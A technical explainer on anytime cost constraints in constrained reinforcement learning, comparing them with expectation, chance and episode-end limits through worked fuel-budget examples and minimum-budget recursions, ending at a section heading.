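# Anytime cost constraints: keeping accumulated cost within budget at every step of an episode

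## What an anytime cost constraint requires

An anytime cost constraint requires the total cost of an agent's actions so far to stay within its budget after every step of a task, with probability one. A vehicle that sets out with a fixed amount of fuel faces such a constraint. It stops when the tank is empty, even if its average consumption over many journeys is low or there is a filling station further down the road. A credit line with a hard ceiling has the same form. The subject belongs to decision theory and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward.

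### The model

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent making a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, and receives a reward. The process then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A run of the process is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, $H$. A policy is a rule for choosing the action at each step. The choice may depend on the current state alone or on the whole history of the episode, and it may be random. The value of a policy is its expected total reward.

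A constrained MDP adds a cost to every action and sets a budget, $B$. The cost at step $t$, written $c_t$, may itself be random: the same stretch of road takes more fuel in a headwind. The sum of the costs up to and including step $k$ is the running cost,

$$C_k = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k .$$

A policy that satisfies the constraint in force is feasible, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest value. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem for an anytime constraint as

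$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}^{\pi}\left[C_k \le B \text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,H\right] = 1,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Reward and cost get quite different treatment here. The objective averages over episodes, so a good episode can make up for a poor one. The constraint does not average at all. If no policy is feasible, McMahan and Zhu set the best value to minus infinity. Their definition also covers several resources at once, say fuel and time, each with its own budget; $B$ is then a list of numbers and the inequality must hold for every entry.

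### Four ways to limit a total

Most work on constrained MDPs uses a weaker limit than an anytime constraint. The four versions that matter differ only in how they treat chance and time.

| Constraint | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $\mathbb{E}[C_H] \le B$ | The average total cost over many episodes is at most $B$. |
| Chance | $\mathbb{P}[C_H > B] \le \delta$ | The total cost exceeds $B$ with probability at most $\delta$, a stated tolerance. |
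| Episode-end | $\mathbb{P}[C_H \le B] = 1$ | The total cost at the end is at most $B$ in every episode. |
| Anytime | $\mathbb{P}[C_k \le B \text{ for every } k \le H] = 1$ | The running cost is at most $B$ after every step of every episode. |

Every policy that satisfies the anytime constraint also satisfies the episode-end constraint, since the last step is one of the steps. Every policy that satisfies the episode-end constraint also satisfies the other two, because a total that never exceeds $B$ has an average of at most $B$ and zero probability of exceeding $B$. The converse of each implication is false in general.

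When only finitely many costs can arise, a limit that holds "with probability one" holds along every history that can occur. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, therefore writes the anytime constraint as a maximum, requiring that the largest running cost over all steps and all possible histories be at most $B$. Feasibility depends on whether the running cost can exceed the budget, however small the probability. The constraint rules out an action that could take the running cost over the budget once in a million episodes, just as it rules out one that could do so in every second episode. The requirement is therefore only sensible where costs have an upper bound. If the cost of every action followed a normal distribution, which has no upper bound, no policy would be feasible for any finite budget.

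Whether such strictness is worthwhile depends on what happens when the budget runs out. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may well not be good enough. McMahan and Zhu make the same point about fuel, adding that there must be enough at each intermediate moment and not only in total. An expectation constraint seems adequate for a monthly advertising budget, where an overrun in one month is a nuisance that savings in the next make up for.

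The expectation, episode-end and anytime constraints admit exactly the same policies when the budget is 0 and the only cost is 1 for entering a dangerous state. Accumulated cost cannot be negative in this case, and a non-negative quantity with an average of zero must be zero with probability one. McMahan and Zhu note that research on avoiding dangerous states falls under this case, and that the techniques from that research do not carry over to budgets in general.

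The literature uses these terms less consistently than the table does. Many writers, including McMahan, use "almost-sure constraint" for the episode-end version, although "almost surely" means "with probability one" in mathematics and applies to the anytime version too.

### When a check at the end is enough

If no cost is ever negative, the running cost never falls, so an episode that is within budget at its final step $H$ was within budget at every earlier step. The episode-end and anytime constraints therefore admit the same policies. Sootla and colleagues use this argument to replace a single limit on the total cost with a limit at every step. This turns one constraint into infinitely many in their infinite-horizon setting, but it lets the agent see at each step how close it is to a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the almost-sure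 limit on total cost with costs between 0 and 1, so the two constraints are equivalent there too.

Both works discount the costs, multiplying the cost at each later step by a further factor below one. The argument still holds, because a discounted cost is still not negative. But the discounted sum no longer measures how much fuel has been used. With a factor of 0.9, two successive costs of 6 add up to 11.4 instead of 12, so a vehicle with a tank of 11.5 could keep its discounted consumption within that limit and still run out of fuel.

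When cost can be recovered, a plan can satisfy an episode-end constraint but break an anytime constraint. McMahan and Zhu represent a filling station as a negative cost, and the repayment of a loan works the same way. Suppose a vehicle starts with 10 units of fuel and has to make a delivery that uses 8 units, a delivery that uses 6, and a stop that puts 6 back. The total at the end is 8 in any order, so the episode-end constraint is satisfied. If the vehicle makes both deliveries first, its running cost goes 8, 14, 8. This breaks the anytime constraint at the second step, where a real vehicle would run out of fuel. If it refuels between the deliveries, the running cost goes 8, 2, 8 and never passes 10.

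### The same constraint as a reserve

It is often more convenient to count down than to count up. Define the reserve after step $k$ as $K_k = B - C_k$, with $K_0 = B$. Each step subtracts its cost,

$$K_k = K_{k-1} - c_k ,$$

and the anytime constraint becomes the condition that $K_k \ge 0$ after every step. Nothing has changed but the sign and the starting point. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, work with a reserve of this kind, the number of units of damage that a system can still take. Research on battery-powered machines arrived at it separately: in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a run is safe if the energy level is non-negative after every finite initial part of it.

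The formula for a simple budget still leaves something out. In the delivery example the vehicle could refuel first, before it has used anything, and its running cost would go −6, 2, 8. That satisfies the anytime constraint, but the reserve after the first step is 16, and if the tank holds only 10 units the plan is impossible. A lower limit on the running cost closes this gap. McMahan and Zhu give the general form

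$$\mathbb{P}\left[L_k \le C_k \le U_k \text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,H\right] = 1,$$

in which the lower limit $L_k$ and the upper limit $U_k$ may differ from step to step. With $L_k = 0$ and $U_k = 10$ throughout, it describes a tank that starts full and holds 10 units. Rising upper limits describe a grant that arrives in instalments. The episode-end constraint is also a special case: make the limits so wide before the last step that no policy can reach them, and set $U_H = B$.

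A fixed negative cost models a filling station somewhat crudely. Under the general form, a stop that would overfill the tank violates the constraint, whereas a real pump shuts off when the tank is full. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021) instead makes certain states reload states, and an action that starts in one of them draws on a full tank, whatever the level was before. The amount of fuel added therefore depends on how much was missing, which no fixed cost per action can express.

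### The two-leg trip

A small example shows how the kind of budget affects the choice of policy. A vehicle has 10 units of fuel for a journey of two legs, so $H = 2$ and $B = 10$. On each leg, it can go fast or slow.

| Leg | Speed | Reward | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 5 | 4 or 8, with equal chance |
| 1 | Slow | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Fast | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | Slow | 1 | 2 |

Only the fuel consumption on a fast first leg is random. The vehicle learns how much fuel it has used, a running cost of 3, 4 or 8, before it chooses its speed for the second leg. The ordinary state records only which leg comes next, so a policy that chooses by state alone must treat all three costs alike, while a policy that uses the history can respond to them. Since the vehicle cannot refuel, the anytime and episode-end constraints are equivalent here.

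### Where the idea comes from

Cost limits that must hold with probability one were studied before the term "anytime constraint" existed. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) considered processes that run forever and required the long-run average cost per step to stay below a given value with probability one. They compared this with the usual limit on expected average cost and found that the two agree for certain classes of MDP but lead to different feasible and optimal policies in many others. Like an anytime constraint, theirs applies to each single run, but it is far more lenient about when costs occur. Any finite excess cost disappears from a long-run average because the number of steps dividing it grows without limit, so a vehicle that ran out of fuel on its first day would still satisfy the constraint.

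Castellano and colleagues constrained the total rather than the average. Each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total over the whole run must stay within a fixed budget with probability one. Accumulated damage never decreases, so a run that ends within budget was within budget at every step. This is therefore an anytime constraint as well, and McMahan and Zhu class it as a special case of theirs. Castellano and colleagues mainly asked how small the budget can be while still permitting safe operation.

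The name and the general theory come from McMahan and Zhu's 2024 AISTATS paper. They allow random costs, negative costs and several budgets, show that the best policy needs only the current state and the cost accumulated so far, and prove that finding this policy is computationally hard in general. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also uses "anytime constraints" for limits that must hold at every step almost surely, and cites McMahan and Zhu.

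### Two other things that sound the same

In computer science, an "anytime algorithm" is one that a user can stop at any point and still get a usable answer. Two papers by Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, use "anytime" in this sense, to mean any round of training rather than any step of an episode. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that improves a policy round by round. It shows that, with enough sample episodes per round, a safe policy leads to another safe policy with high probability, so the user can stop training after any round. The paper counts a policy as safe if its expected discounted cost is within the limit. This is an expectation constraint, so a policy can satisfy it at every round of training and still exceed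 the limit in a particular episode.

Anytime constraints are also confused with limits on each single step, usually called instantaneous constraints. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates such limits, which apply to the current action, state or cost, from limits on accumulated cost, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise treats the two as distinct problems. People mix up anytime and instantaneous constraints because both must hold at every step, but an instantaneous constraint doesn't count cost from earlier steps. Two successive costs of 8 satisfy a limit of 10 per step but exceed an anytime budget of 10, because they total 16. A per-step limit of 5 would forbid a single cost of 8, even though an anytime budget of 10 could allow it.

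### Terms for computational difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of operations it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. With $H = 50$ steps and two actions available at each, an algorithm that needs $H^3$ operations performs 125,000, while one that tries every sequence of actions goes through $2^H$, or about $10^{15}$, sequences. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. No polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think unlikely, but many individual cases may be easy. An approximation scheme (short for fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS) is an algorithm that comes within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best value, in time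 polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$.

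## Behaviour that other budgets allow and an anytime budget forbids

A policy can satisfy an expectation, chance or episode-end constraint and still leave a vehicle without fuel. This happens differently under each constraint, and an example with one or two steps can show each case. The budget is 10 unless otherwise stated.

### Overspending now and recovering later

A shop with a credit line of 10 might want to buy stock for 14, expecting to get 6 back from early sales. Its running cost would peak at 14 and end at 8. In practice the bank would refuse the purchase, so the sales would never happen. The model doesn't include this refusal, so it continues to the second step as if the purchase had gone through. The episode-end constraint is then satisfied, because it depends only on the final sum of 8.

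An episode-end constraint limits only the final total, so the height of the peak makes no difference. Costs of 1,000 and −992 also add up to 8. But like an anytime constraint, it must hold in every possible episode. If the 6 is recovered with probability 0.99, one episode in a hundred ends at 14 and the plan is infeasible.

A limit on a long-run average, like the one that Ross and Varadarajan studied, does not even set a deadline for the recovery. In *Adaptive Policies for Sequential Sampling under Incomplete Information and a Cost Constraint*, Burnetas and Kanavetas (2012) considered an experimenter who draws one sample per period from one of several populations, each with a known cost per sample. The experimenter wants the highest average outcome, while the expected average cost per period must not exceed $C_0$ in the long run. This limit allows long periods of overspending if later periods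 offset them, and Burnetas and Kanavetas suggest instead requiring the expected average cost over the first $n$ periods to be at most $C_0$ for every $n$. If the requirement applied to actual rather than expected cost, it would be an anytime constraint with an upper limit of $nC_0$ on total cost after step $n$.

### Averaging over lucky and unlucky episodes

On the two-leg trip, extra fuel brings more reward on the second leg than on the first. Going fast on leg 2 uses 3 more units than going slow and earns 5 more. On leg 1 it uses 3 more units on average and earns only 3 more. The best policy under an expectation constraint therefore always goes fast on leg 2 and spends what remains of the average on leg 1. If it goes fast on leg 1 with probability $p$, its expected fuel consumption is

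$$6p + 3(1-p) + 5 = 8 + 3p ,$$

which reaches 10 at $p = 2/3$. Its value is $5p + 2(1-p) + 6$, which also comes to 10.

The vehicle is then equally likely to need 8, 9 or 13 units of fuel. The average is exactly 10, but a vehicle that needs 13 units runs out on the second leg. Fuel left over from the other journeys offsets the shortfall in the average but doesn't help the stranded vehicle. The best policy under the anytime constraint has a value of 8.5. The best policy under the expectation constraint has a value of 10, but this includes the full reward for journeys that the vehicle cannot complete.

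An expectation constraint can also restrict an agent because of events that it knows will not happen. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example by Haviv in which the expected frequency of visits to certain bad states must not exceed 0.125. Half of all runs enter a region where the frequency is 0.2 whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent reaches a state where it chooses between two actions, which lead to rewards of 10 and 20 per step. The action with the higher reward leads to a frequency of 0.1, which by itself is within the limit. But the average over both halves would be $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$, so the agent has to take the lower reward because of a region that it can no longer enter.

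The opposite effect is also possible. In an example that Chong and colleagues call "Squander or save", the winner of an unlikely lottery can do anything without violating a constraint on average cost, because such an improbable branch hardly affects the average. Under an anytime constraint, the amount an agent can still spend depends on what it has already spent in the current episode, not on what would have happened with different luck.

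A paper with "hard" in its title may still limit only average cost. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) bounds expected cost in each episode of learning. During the search, its learner picks at random between a baseline policy and a candidate policy, and the limit applies to the average over that choice.

### Counting breaches without measuring them

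Under a chance constraint with a tolerance of 1/2, the best policy on the trip goes fast on both legs. It uses 9 or 13 units with equal chance, so it exceeds the budget with probability 1/2. Its value is 11, the highest any policy can reach on this trip. After a first leg that used 8 units, the vehicle could still go slow and finish on exactly 10. It goes fast instead because that earns 5 more and the constraint permits a breach in half of all episodes. A smaller tolerance makes breaches rarer but doesn't reduce their size. At a tolerance of 0.01, the best policy still uses 13 units in one episode out of a hundred.

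Once the running cost has passed the limit and cannot come back down, a constraint that only counts breaches does nothing to discourage further spending. Suppose the trip had a third leg with the same speeds, rewards and fuel consumption as the second. A vehicle that has already used 13 units would finish on 15 if it went slow and on 18 if it went fast. Both count as one breach, so the agent goes fast for the higher reward. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) shows how to limit the probability that life-cycle cost exceeds a threshold, using a term that counts the violation once, at the end of the planning horizon. A plan that ends slightly over the threshold therefore counts the same as one that ends at ten times the threshold.

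### Ending the episode at the breach

A different approach is to stop the agent when it overspends. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced "RL with knapsack constraints", in which an episode ends after $H$ steps or as soon as the running cost exceeds the budget. The paper's examples are a game that ends when the player runs out of energy and a robot that stops when it has used up its energy. The only deterrent to overspending is the loss of the reward that the agent would have earned in the rest of the episode. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward it collected before the breach, which gives it an incentive to choose unsafe actions.

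On the two-leg trip, the best policy under this rule is again to go fast on both legs. The breach comes on the last leg, when the agent has no later reward to lose, and the value formula that Chen and colleagues use still counts the reward for the step that breaks the budget. Withholding that reward would prevent the breach here, because after a first leg of 8 units, going fast would earn nothing and going slow would earn 1.

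Early termination would not be enough in general to keep the agent within budget. It only lowers the expected reward of a risky action, and the agent will still take that action if the reward is high enough. A small change to one of the paper's examples shows this. The budget is 0.5. A safe action costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. A risky action costs 0 or 1 with equal chance and leads to a reward of 0.8. The reward comes one step later, so if the agent incurs a cost of 1, the episode ends before it receives the reward. The risky action is therefore worth 0.4 on average, and the safe one is better. Under an expectation constraint, the risky action would be allowed because its expected cost is 0.5, and the agent would receive the full 0.8. But if the safe reward were 0.3, the risky action would be better even with early termination, and the agent would break the budget in half of all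 episodes.

Sometimes it is right to model a breach of the budget as a penalty. For example, a player whose character runs out of energy loses only the rest of that game and can start again with full energy. McMahan and Zhu's objection applies when the breach itself does harm, such as when a vehicle runs out of fuel far from help.

Other work on knapsack constraints sets one budget for the whole of learning. In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020), each resource has a total that the learner should not exceed over $K$ episodes. With 100 episodes and a total of 1,000, a single episode could use 500 as long as the other 99 together used no more than 500.

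### A general result and a gap in its proof

McMahan and Zhu state in Corollary 1 the general result that policies that are optimal or nearly optimal under expectation constraints, chance constraints or their variants can violate an anytime constraint by any amount. Solving a problem with one of these other constraints and a smaller budget, to be safe, can produce a policy that is arbitrarily far from the best one.

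The construction has one state, two actions and two steps. At the first step, both actions cost $B$ or 0 with equal chance and earn nothing. At the second, the agent can buy something worth $x$ at a cost of $B$, or do nothing for free. The best policy under the anytime constraint is to buy only if the first cost was 0, which has a value of $x/2$. Under the expectation constraint, the agent can ignore the first cost and buy with probability 1/2. The expected total cost is then $B/2 + B/2 = B$ and the value is again $x/2$, but the total cost is $2B$ in a quarter of episodes. The first policy also satisfies the expectation constraint, but that constraint does not favour it over the second. An expectation-constrained problem always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

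McMahan and Zhu make the overrun as large as they like by changing the first cost to $B/(2\delta)$ with probability $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. The expected first cost is still $B/2$, so the same policy satisfies the expectation constraint. With $B = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that policy accumulates a total cost of 510 in one episode out of 200.

In this version, both actions carry the oversized cost, which alone exceeds $B$ for any $\delta$ below 1/2. No policy is then feasible under the anytime constraint, so the example cannot show that an expectation constraint leads an agent to pass over a safe policy. The version for chance constraints multiplies the unavoidable cost by a further factor and has the same problem.

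A zero-cost action closes this gap. The 2020 knapsack paper offers a precedent with its "null action", which a learner can select at the start of an episode for zero reward and zero consumption. One example is a single step with a budget of 10 and three actions.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 | 1,000 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| Steady | 0.9 | 10 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

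Risky has an expected cost of $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, so it satisfies the expectation constraint. It has the highest value, but it overruns the budget by 990 in one episode out of a hundred. It also satisfies a chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.01. If the cost is instead $10/\delta$ with probability $\delta$, the expected cost remains 10 while the overrun grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. The anytime constraint excludes Risky, which leaves Steady as the best choice with a value of 0.9. The first part of the corollary therefore holds even when a safe policy is nearly as good.

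### Why a smaller budget does not help

Someone with software for expectation constraints might set the budget below 10 to leave a margin. This works fairly well on the two-leg trip. With an expected budget between 8 and 10, the best policy still has some probability of taking the first leg fast, and so of needing 13 units. At exactly 8, the best policy goes slow and then fast, never uses more than 8 units, and has a value of 8, only 0.5 less than the best value under the anytime constraint.

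With the three actions in the table, no positive budget is low enough to rule out Risky. Risky earns 0.1 per unit of expected cost and Steady only 0.09, so for any budget $B'$ between 0 and 10, the best policy chooses Risky with probability $B'/10$ and Idle otherwise. Even with $B' = 1$, one episode in a thousand has a cost of 1,000. A budget of zero excludes Risky, but it also excludes Steady, and the value falls to 0. McMahan and Zhu reach the same conclusion with their two-step example, where the unavoidable first cost averages $B/2$. A policy that ignores this cost is safe only if it never buys. Ensuring that requires lowering the budget to $B/2$, which reduces the value from $x/2$ to 0.

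Tightening works even less well for chance constraints. Risky exceeds every budget below 1,000 with probability 0.01, so cutting the budget from 10 to 5 does not help exclude it and instead excludes Steady, which now exceeds the budget every time. Reducing the tolerance makes Risky rarer, but any positive tolerance still allows it with some probability, and at zero tolerance the chance constraint becomes an episode-end constraint.

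McMahan and Zhu describe a stranger effect, in which the agent buys only when it has already exceeded its budget. In their two-step example, let the first cost be $B$ with probability $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, let the tolerance also be $\delta$, and set the budget below $B$. A first cost of $B$ breaks the reduced budget and uses up the whole tolerance. The agent then buys, because a larger breach counts no more than a small one. When the first cost is 0, the agent refrains, because buying would cause an additional breach. Its value is $\delta x$, while the best policy under the anytime constraint buys only when the first cost is 0 and has a value of $(1-\delta)x$.

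Changing the budget does not fix the timing problem of an episode-end constraint, which checks only the final total. A budget below 8 excludes a cost of 14 followed by −6, which total 8, but it also excludes two costs of 4, whose running total never exceeds 8. A cost of 14 followed by −14 totals 0, so no nonnegative budget excludes it.

McMahan and Zhu claim that no change of budget can guarantee feasibility under early termination. This is true when a single cost can exceed the whole budget, as with Risky, because the episode can end only after that cost is incurred. The claim is too strong when no single cost exceeds some $c_{\max} \le B$ and the episode ends at the breach. A terminating budget of $B - c_{\max}$ then keeps the running cost within $B$, because the last step can add at most $c_{\max}$. But the smaller budget can lower the best achievable value. On the two-leg trip, $c_{\max}$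 is 8, which leaves a budget of 2, so every episode ends after the first leg and the best value is 5 instead of 8.5.

### What an anytime budget still permits

An anytime constraint limits the running cost, but not how fast the agent reaches that limit. An agent with a budget of 10 units can use it all at the first step, provided that the remaining steps can cost nothing.

If the pace matters, the upper limit can rise from step to step. Limits of 5 after the first leg and 10 after the second would rule out a fast first leg, which might use 8 units. The best remaining policy goes slow and then fast, with a value of 8. A limit on each step, the kind that *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies, has the same effect here if it is set at 5 per leg. However, rising limits let the agent carry unused allowance forward, so after a first leg that uses 3 units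 it has 7 for the second, compared with 5 under the per-leg limit.

The constraint also covers only the harm that the cost function measures. A careful journey and a dangerous one count equally against a fuel budget if they use the same amount of fuel. McMahan and Zhu treat fuel and the safety of the route as separate considerations in their driving example, and each needs its own cost and budget. Castellano and colleagues count damaging events, so a scratched bumper and a wrecked car would each add one unit. A guarantee "with probability one" then limits the number of damaging events but not their severity.

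### The objection that the constraint is too cautious

An anytime constraint can seem absurdly strict when the excess is tiny and improbable. Suppose Steady costs 10 in nearly every episode but 10.01 in one out of a million. The constraint excludes it, and the best value in the three-action example falls from 0.9 to 0. Few people would give up that much to avoid a one-in-a-million overrun of 0.01. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best value is in general a discontinuous function of costs and budgets. Their example has one free action that earns nothing and another that costs exactly $B$ and earns $x$. If the second action's cost rises at all, the best value drops from $x$ to 0. If costs are unbounded, no policy is feasible, so the constraint can't be used to choose between policies.

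The objection is weaker for a fuel tank than for a budget of money or working time, because the tank runs out whether the journey needs 10.01 units or 13.

Unbounded costs usually come from the model rather than the system it describes. A normal distribution may fit an engine's fuel consumption well in the middle of the range, but the engine cannot burn more than its pump delivers. A modeller can cut the distribution off at that physical maximum without excluding any cost that could occur. McMahan and Zhu assume a finite maximum cost of this kind for their approximation algorithms. Cutting the distribution off lower means accepting a risk. If each of 50 steps has a one-in-a-million chance of a cost above the cut-off, up to one episode in 20,000 can go over budget. The real system then satisfies only a chance constraint, even though the model satisfies the anytime constraint.

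An anytime constraint also has the advantage of requiring no estimates of small probabilities. If a chance constraint has a tolerance of one in a million, then without other knowledge it would take about three million independent episodes without a breach to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a breach is below that tolerance. However, no number of episodes can prove that a cost is impossible, so that knowledge has to come from another source, such as the capacity of a pump or the terms of a contract.

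Some of the apparent caution comes from policies that do not track their accumulated cost. McMahan and Zhu point out that such a policy must either be overly conservative or risk exceeding the budget. An agent that tracks its accumulated cost can take a high-cost action when the remaining budget covers the worst case and avoid it otherwise.

The constraint can be relaxed to allow harmless overruns, but the relaxation has to match the kind of overrun. McMahan and Zhu also study policies whose running cost may reach $B + \varepsilon$ in any episode. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this would readmit the version of Steady that occasionally costs 10.01. It would not readmit an action that costs 1,000 once in a million episodes. That requires a tolerance in probability, which later work adds to anytime constraints. Chen and colleagues suggest softening their own budgets in another way, with a penalty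 proportional to the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit. A cost of 10.01 then reduces the value slightly instead of dropping it to zero.

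## The smallest budget that can be kept with certainty

Before looking for the best policy, it makes sense to check whether any policy is feasible, since even the most economical one may exceed the budget. With a single budget and a fixed number of steps, this check is easy because one backward pass through the episode gives the smallest sufficient budget for every state.

### Working backwards from the last step

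Let the minimum budget $m_h(s)$ be the smallest remaining budget with which an agent in state $s$, about to take step $h$, can be certain of staying within budget until the end of the episode. No more cost can accumulate after the last step, so $m_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state.

Suppose an agent with reserve $k$ takes an action that costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$. Its new reserve, $k - c$, must not be negative, and it must also be at least $m_{h+1}(s')$, the amount needed from there on. Both conditions hold if $k$ is at least $c + \max(0, m_{h+1}(s'))$. The agent chooses the action but not the outcome, so it needs enough for the worst outcome that can occur. The reserve required for action $a$ is therefore

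$$q_h(s,a) = \max_{(c,s')\ \text{possible}} \big[\, c + \max\big(0,\ m_{h+1}(s')\big) \big],$$

and the minimum budget is the requirement of the cheapest action,

$$m_h(s) = \min_a\, q_h(s,a).$$

A feasible policy exists exactly when $m_1(s_0) \le B$, where $s_0$ is the initial state. If this holds, the agent can take the action that requires the smallest budget at every step and will always have enough left for the next one. If it does not, every action has a possible outcome that leaves the remaining budget below zero or below the minimum for the next state. A sequence of such outcomes ends in a breach, because the minimum after the last step is 0. The sequence has at most $H$ steps, each with positive probability, so the breach also has positive probability. The same is true of random policies, since they still take some action with positive probability at each step.

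The comparison with zero in the formula makes this an anytime constraint. The shop that buys stock for 14 and then gets 6 back has a minimum budget of −6 before the second step, so it could be 6 over its limit at that point and still recover in time. The formula replaces −6 with 0, which gives a minimum budget of 14 before the first step. Without that replacement, the result would be $14 - 6 = 8$, the smallest budget that satisfies the episode-end constraint. McMahan gives the recursions for both constraints, and they differ only in this comparison.

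On the two-leg trip, the calculation starts with leg 2.

| Leg | Speed | Highest fuel use | Needed afterwards | Reserve required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fast | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Slow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Fast | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | Slow | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The minimum budget is 2 before leg 2 and 5 before leg 1. A vehicle with 10 units can therefore complete the trip, but no policy guarantees that one with 4 units will.

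### Why probabilities do not matter

The formula contains no probabilities, so a fast first leg requires a reserve of 10 no matter how rarely it uses 8 units. The requirement would fall to $4 + 2 = 6$ only if using 8 units were impossible.

The policy that needs the smallest budget can have a much higher average cost than another policy. Suppose an agent has one step left and can take either an action that always costs 6 or one that costs 7 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The second action costs 0.07 on average, but the minimum budget is 6, and an agent with exactly 6 units left must take the first action.

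A missing outcome, however, makes the result wrong. If the modeller leaves out a headwind that raises consumption on the slow second leg from 2 to 3, the calculated minimum for the whole trip is one unit too low, and the modeller can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

According to McMahan, the computation takes on the order of $HS^2A$ operations when costs depend only on the step, state and action. With $H = 50$ steps, $S = 100$ states and $A = 4$ actions, that is about two million. Random costs add little computation if the cost and the next state are independent given the action, as in the model that McMahan and Zhu use. The worst case then combines the highest possible cost with the next state that requires the largest budget, so the algorithm can look for each separately. The size of the costs also matters little because the algorithm only adds and compares them, so a budget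 of a billion takes the same number of operations as a budget of 10.

The method requires a single budget. If fuel and time each have a limit, one route may need less fuel and another less time, so there may be no single smallest budget to pass back to the previous step. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any feasible policy is NP-hard with more than one budget.

### A test for each action

The agent can use the same figures to identify safe actions. With reserve $k$, it can safely take action $a$ if $q_h(s,a) \le k$, and a policy is feasible exactly when it never takes an action that fails this test. The agent therefore only has to compare two numbers to account for every possible future. Castellano and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their damage budgets. On the two-leg trip with 10 units, both speeds pass the test on leg 1. If the vehicle goes fast and uses 8 units, its reserve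 is 2, so only the slow speed passes on leg 2.

The reserve must cover later costs as well as the action's highest immediate cost. With a tank of 9 units, a check of the immediate cost alone would allow a fast first leg, which uses at most 8. If the vehicle does use 8, it has 1 unit left, but even the slow second leg needs 2. The vehicle is then still within budget but cannot continue without exceeding it. The full test excludes the fast first leg from the start, because $q$ is 10 and the tank holds only 9.

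McMahan and Zhu use the one-step check to list the combinations of state and running cost that their algorithm should consider. The list can include paths that later become infeasible. They prove that it is exact if every state has a zero-cost action at every step, because the agent can then always stop accumulating cost. This condition holds for a car that can park anywhere but not for an aircraft in flight.

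The recursion also assumes that the reserve can grow without limit. If the pump shuts off when the tank is full, the only change needed is to set any requirement above the tank's capacity to infinity, because no vehicle could meet it.

### Runs without an end

Researchers in formal verification, which uses proofs to establish that a system meets its specification, had studied the same condition for systems that run forever. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* traces the usual energy model to *Resource Interfaces* by Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues (2003) and *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints* by Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2008).

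An energy game is played on a finite graph. In some states the controller chooses the next transition, and in the others an opponent does. Each transition raises or lowers the energy level by a whole number. The controller wins if the level never falls below zero, however long the game lasts. The smallest starting level from which it can guarantee a win is called the minimum initial credit, and it is the same quantity as the minimum budget.

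The backward recursion still applies, but there is no last step to start from. Instead, one can compute the minimum budget for one remaining step, then for two, and so on until the values stop changing. This may take a very long time. Suppose a ship can stay at sea using 1 unit of fuel per step, or use 1,000,000 units in one step to reach port, where it needs no more fuel. With $n$ steps left, the minimum budget is $n$ until $n$ reaches 1,000,000, when going to port uses no more fuel than staying at sea. The minimum then stays at 1,000,000, a seven-digit number that takes a million rounds to reach.

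The figures can keep rising only for a limited time. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, note that a winning controller needs only one fixed choice per state. Under such a policy the opponent cannot force a cycle that loses energy, so the largest possible loss occurs on a path that visits no state twice. With $S$ states and transitions that change the level by at most $W$, this loss is less than $SW$. Any figure that reaches $SW$ must therefore be infinite, and the calculation can stop. Its running time is polynomial in $S$ and $W$, which is called pseudo-polynomial because $W$ can be exponential in its number of digits.

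No polynomial-time algorithm for energy games was known when Chatterjee and Doyen wrote, and the 2020 paper on consumption MDPs still described the question as open. The problem is in both NP and coNP, meaning that "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the endless horizon. In an episode of $H$ steps, the recursion needs only $H$ rounds, even if the figures would keep changing in a longer episode.

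### Chance in place of an opponent

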